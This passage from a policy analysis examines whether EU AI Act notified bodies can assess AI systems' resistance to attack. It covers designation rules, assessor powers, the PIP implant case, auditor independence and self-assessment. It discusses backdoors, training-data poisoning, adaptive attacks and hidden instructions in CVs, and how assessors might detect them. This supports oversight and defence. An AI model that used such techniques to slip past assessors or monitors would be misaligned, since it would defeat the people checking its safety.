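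If the teams defeat 80% of unapproved tools and 50% of approved ones, 36 tools per group are enough to detect the difference. If approval lowers the defeat rate only to 70%, each group needs about 290 tools, and there may not be that many suitable products. The hours needed to defeat each tool would probably be a better measure, because skilled teams might defeat every tool, as AISI did with the language models it tested, even if the approved ones took ten times as long.

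If approved tools took no longer to defeat than unapproved ones, regulators would have to change what they assess. If approved tools took longer to defeat at first but lost that advantage within a year, four or five years would be too long for a certificate to last.

The trial would not show how often real attackers strike, or whether they would move from approved tools to easier targets. Testing 72 tools for 20 days each would also take 1,440 working days per round, or between six and seven years of one expert's time.

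## Whether notified bodies can judge resistance to attack

A trial of that size would take years, and notified bodies will have to decide sooner. The less a standard specifies, the more their verdicts depend on the individual assessor. If prEN 18282 lets the X-ray company choose the attacks and the limit, the notified body has to judge both choices and how well the company carried out the attacks.

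### How a testing company becomes a notified body

A testing company applies to its country's notifying authority to become a notified body, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body, which checks that testers and certifiers are competent. Without a certificate, it must document that it meets the requirements, according to Springlex's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*. Under the European Commission's *Article 28*, the authority may not sell assessments or advice, and the officials who examine an application may not decide on it. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if there is an accreditation certificate and two months if there isn't. If doubts about a body's competence arise later, the Commission must investigate where necessary, according to Mishcon de Reya's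 *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*.

A designation covers only certain kinds of system, which are specified by codes from a list the Omnibus added. A body that wants to assess the X-ray tool needs one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video. Other codes cover text, audio, generative AI and agents. No code covers attacks, so the company can't use the list to find out which bodies are good at judging resistance to them.

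The European Commission's *Article 31* indirectly requires some knowledge of attacks. A notified body must always have enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. It may use outside specialists, but its own staff must be able to judge their work. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. These rules exclude some of the people who know most about attacks, because they work for AI developers or advise them.

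Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, consider the accreditation standards for notified bodies well suited to the task. They work for Germany's accreditation body, so they are defending a system they help to run. For assessments under the Act's own procedure, European accreditation bodies recommend EN ISO/IEC 17065, a general standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such a certifier can examine both a product and the organisation behind it. That doesn't establish that its staff could design an adaptive attack, which even the inventors of many defences have failed to do well.

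### What Annex VII lets an assessor do

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body considerable powers, most of which also apply to medical devices under the amended Article 43(3).

| Power | When the body may use it | Use for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| See the training, validation and test data | Where relevant and necessary for its task | Re-read a sample of films and trace them to their hospitals |
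| Demand more evidence or more tests | When it needs them for a proper assessment | Ask for access logs, or for an adaptive attack |
| Test the system itself | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it | Hire specialists to attack the tool |
| See the trained model and its parameters | After a reasoned request, once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient | Attack a full copy and look for signs of tampering |
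| Visit the developer's premises and audit periodically | During surveillance of the quality management system | Check whether the company follows its own rules for changing labels |

A notified body's most useful power against poisoning is the power to demand more evidence, which includes access logs and file fingerprints. If the provider never kept these records, the notified body can't recover them, but it can conclude that the evidence is inadequate. If a system fails the Act's requirements for training data, the notified body must refuse the certificate, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

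Under the Act, a notified body can get access to the model only after other means have proved insufficient, which works poorly for attack testing. If testers without a copy of the model fail to fool the tool, the company can say that the other means were sufficient and that the body has no reason to see the model. The body could base a reasoned request on the proof that queries cannot find some backdoors, at least where the company can't document its pre-trained network. The company could also offer access from the start.

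The publisher of that network may have no obligation to the company. Article 25(4) of the Act requires suppliers of AI components to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider. It exempts components that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. An ordinary image-recognition network would normally be exempt, so neither the company nor the notified body could use this rule to get the publisher's training records.

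Small providers may also submit simplified technical documentation, using a form that notified bodies must accept. An assessor can still ask for more information, but needs to know what is missing to do so.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that examining a product once is inconclusive for black-box or continuously learning systems, and that an assessor must also examine how the organisation handles changes. They criticised the Commission's Omnibus proposal because it would have allowed assessors to examine only the organisation in some cases. The European Union's final text avoids this. It requires an assessment of the quality management system and keeps the powers over data, tests and models.

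### Few bodies and long queues

The Commission must publish a list of the bodies designated under the Act and what each may assess, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*. The list will probably stay short for some time. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, expected in 2026 that designation procedures might start only in early 2027, once the EU and national governments had adopted the necessary rules. Germany's implementing law passed the upper house only in July 2026, when the testing industry's association urged authorities to set up their procedures quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

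In the meantime, an existing device body can use the Omnibus's interim power only if its designation assessment covered, among other things, experience with the relevant types of AI. A body designated in 2020 may never have had to show such experience, so authorities will have to choose between excluding many bodies and accepting weak evidence.

The interim power may also end too early. Recital 18 of the Omnibus describes it as lasting 18 months, until January 2028, but the duties for regulated products begin in August 2028. The article sets only a deadline for applying, so a body might argue that it can keep using the power while its application is pending. If a body applied on the last day and designation took 18 months, it would be designated about a year after the duties began.

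Designating notified bodies and certifying devices were both slow under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Testing companies could apply for designation as notified bodies from November 2017, but only 20 had been designated when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk class.

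Assessment is also expensive. Device bodies have to publish their standard fees, which are commonly several hundred euros an hour. At €350 an hour, one expert attacking the X-ray tool for 20 working days would cost €56,000, excluding review of the rest of the file. The Cyber Resilience Act will increase demand for the same experts. Member states must strive to have enough notified bodies under that law by 11 December 2026, according to a provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Notification* (2024).

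The industry's own associations have warned of a shortage. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's view that too few bodies could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. The German association TÜV-Verband and its partner TÜV AI.Lab call for independent tests of the most advanced AI models and more testing expertise in *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*. Both associations represent companies that sell assessments, and Team-NB's members would also benefit if they could carry their device designations over to AI without a full new examination. Their complaint about delay is credible because it matches the record under device law, but their members have an obvious reason to call themselves competent.

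### Eight announced visits to an implant factory

The best-known failure of a notified body involved a much simpler product than an AI system. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. The assessors made eight announced visits between November 1998 and November 2008, but never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. In March 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind.

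PIP had deceived its assessors, and its founder went to prison for fraud. But a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP had not bought enough approved silicone. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

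In its 2017 judgment, case C-219/15, the court held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old device directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

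An X-ray company could deceive an assessor in much the same way, by presenting one set of films and training its tool on another. The equivalent of checking invoices would be checking that the digital fingerprints of the films in the file match those in the training program's log.

The PIP judgment is of limited help with attacks, because the notified body's duty begins only when there is evidence of a problem, and an attacker may leave none. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation goes further and requires an unannounced audit at least every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act mentions periodic audits but doesn't require unannounced ones. The X-ray company would therefore face both kinds of audit, while a face-recognition provider might never face an unannounced one.

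### Who pays the assessor

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid for its visits, and AI providers will choose and pay their notified bodies too. A body known for finding weaknesses may lose customers to one that finds fewer. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for giving assessment to private bodies under contract to the providers. A body risks its designation and reputation if a scandal follows, but that risk is small for attacks that nobody notices.

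*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) shows the effect of such payments through an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

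This is strong evidence that payment can corrupt an audit, and that regulators can reduce the corruption. European notified bodies are larger, and authorities supervise them more closely, so the bias may be smaller. But another engineer could repeat the Gujarat auditors' measurements the next day. If an assessor stops attacking the X-ray tool after three days because the client is impatient, no one will detect this unless someone else attacks the tool properly.

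### Whether two assessors would agree

Nobody appears to have published a study in which two notified bodies assessed the same AI system. Peer review in machine learning gives some idea of how often they might disagree. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently judge the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed on about 23%, and each rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

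Some of the agreement was luck. If each committee had accepted 23% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%. A common measure of agreement corrects for this:

agreement beyond chance = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score here is 1 − 23/35, or about 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Notified bodies might agree more, because they can ask for more evidence and don't have to choose among applicants for a limited number of places. They might agree less if they test with different attacks.

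A draft European standard, prEN 18285, may narrow the differences. According to VDE, a German engineering association with its own testing business, it describes the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. IPEX also lists planned Commission guidelines on the competence and designation of assessment bodies. Both could lead assessors to ask for the same documents, but two assessors who read the same attack report could still disagree about whether the attacker was competent.

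### Ways to make assessors better

Regulators have several remedies to choose from:

| Remedy | What it improves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison rounds | Shows which bodies miss known weaknesses | Needs realistic test products and cover stories |
| Public test laboratory | Gives every body access to scarce attack specialists | Can become a bottleneck itself |
| Shared attack library | Stops bodies from testing with outdated attacks | Providers may train against it |
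| Random assignment | Stops providers from choosing a lenient body | Bodies differ in specialism, language and waiting time |
| Published reasons for decisions | Lets outsiders compare what bodies accept | Details may help attackers |

In a blind comparison round, an authority would plant weaknesses in an X-ray tool, such as a backdoor or a signature check that accepts old films under new names, and send the same tool to several notified bodies through a cover company. It should also send a sound tool, because a body that rejects everything would otherwise look excellent. If a body found eight of ten planted weaknesses, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%. One round can therefore identify very poor assessors but can't rank the good ones.

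A public laboratory would do more to give notified bodies the skill they need. Article 31 lets them use outside specialists, so a European laboratory could carry out adaptive attacks for all of them, much as AISI tests language models in Britain. The Act already provides for public testing facilities to support market surveillance. The laboratory's staff would see many systems, and weaknesses they found in one X-ray reader could help them test the next. The laboratory could also maintain the shared attack library and keep some of the attacks secret.

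Random assignment deals with the conflict over payment. If one body in five would wrongly pass a weak tool, a provider that knows which one can always get a certificate by choosing it, while a provider assigned a body at random has a 20% chance. Annex VII requires providers to declare that they haven't lodged the same application with another body. This stops them from collecting several verdicts at once, but not from choosing a lenient body. Authorities could begin by drawing lots only among bodies with the right codes and a short waiting time.

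Publishing reasons would be the easiest remedy, because notified bodies must already give them to the provider. A summary could say which kinds of attack the assessors tried, how long they spent and which limit they accepted, without describing any remaining weaknesses. A clinic or another notified body could then see that one assessor had spent 20 days attacking a tool and another had spent two days.

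### The case for letting providers assess themselves

Even with these remedies, having experts examine every product before sale, as the Act does, could be a poor use of the few experts available. Under the rival approach, providers assess their own systems and authorities check a selection afterwards. American carmakers, for example, certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government buys cars from dealers, tests them and can order recalls.

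Relying on market surveillance instead of outside approval before sale has advantages for judging resistance to attack. A market surveillance authority can test the product customers use, with the latest methods and without warning, and it isn't paid by the provider. It can concentrate on suspicious or widely used systems, while a notified body has to assess whoever applies. Providers can sell a good product, or repair a weak one, without waiting a year for an appointment. And since nobody outside the company has approved the system, clinics and employers are less likely to trust a certificate too much.

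The approach depends on enough inspections and high enough penalties. Suppose a hiring-software company with an annual turnover of €5 million is deciding whether to pay €56,000 for a proper attack test. Fines for breaching the requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, but a small company pays at most the lower figure, here €150,000. If the company cares only about the fine, it will pay for the test only if it thinks there is at least a 37% chance that an authority will catch it without one. An order to withdraw the product would do the company much more harm, so authorities would need to use that power and be known to use it.

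They would also need the same standards across the EU, or providers could settle where enforcement is weakest. TÜV-Verband has called for a European product safety agency for similar reasons, although its members would probably gain from stricter checks.

Self-assessment is most defensible where an authority can repeat the important tests later and most of the harm can be reversed. A hiring tool that can be fooled by hidden instructions fits fairly well, because an authority can submit doctored CVs at any time and the employer can interview the candidates again. Self-assessment is less suitable for the X-ray tool, since a patient whose tuberculosis is missed may infect other people before anyone checks the result. An inspector who arrives two years after the sale may also find no training records to check for poisoning.
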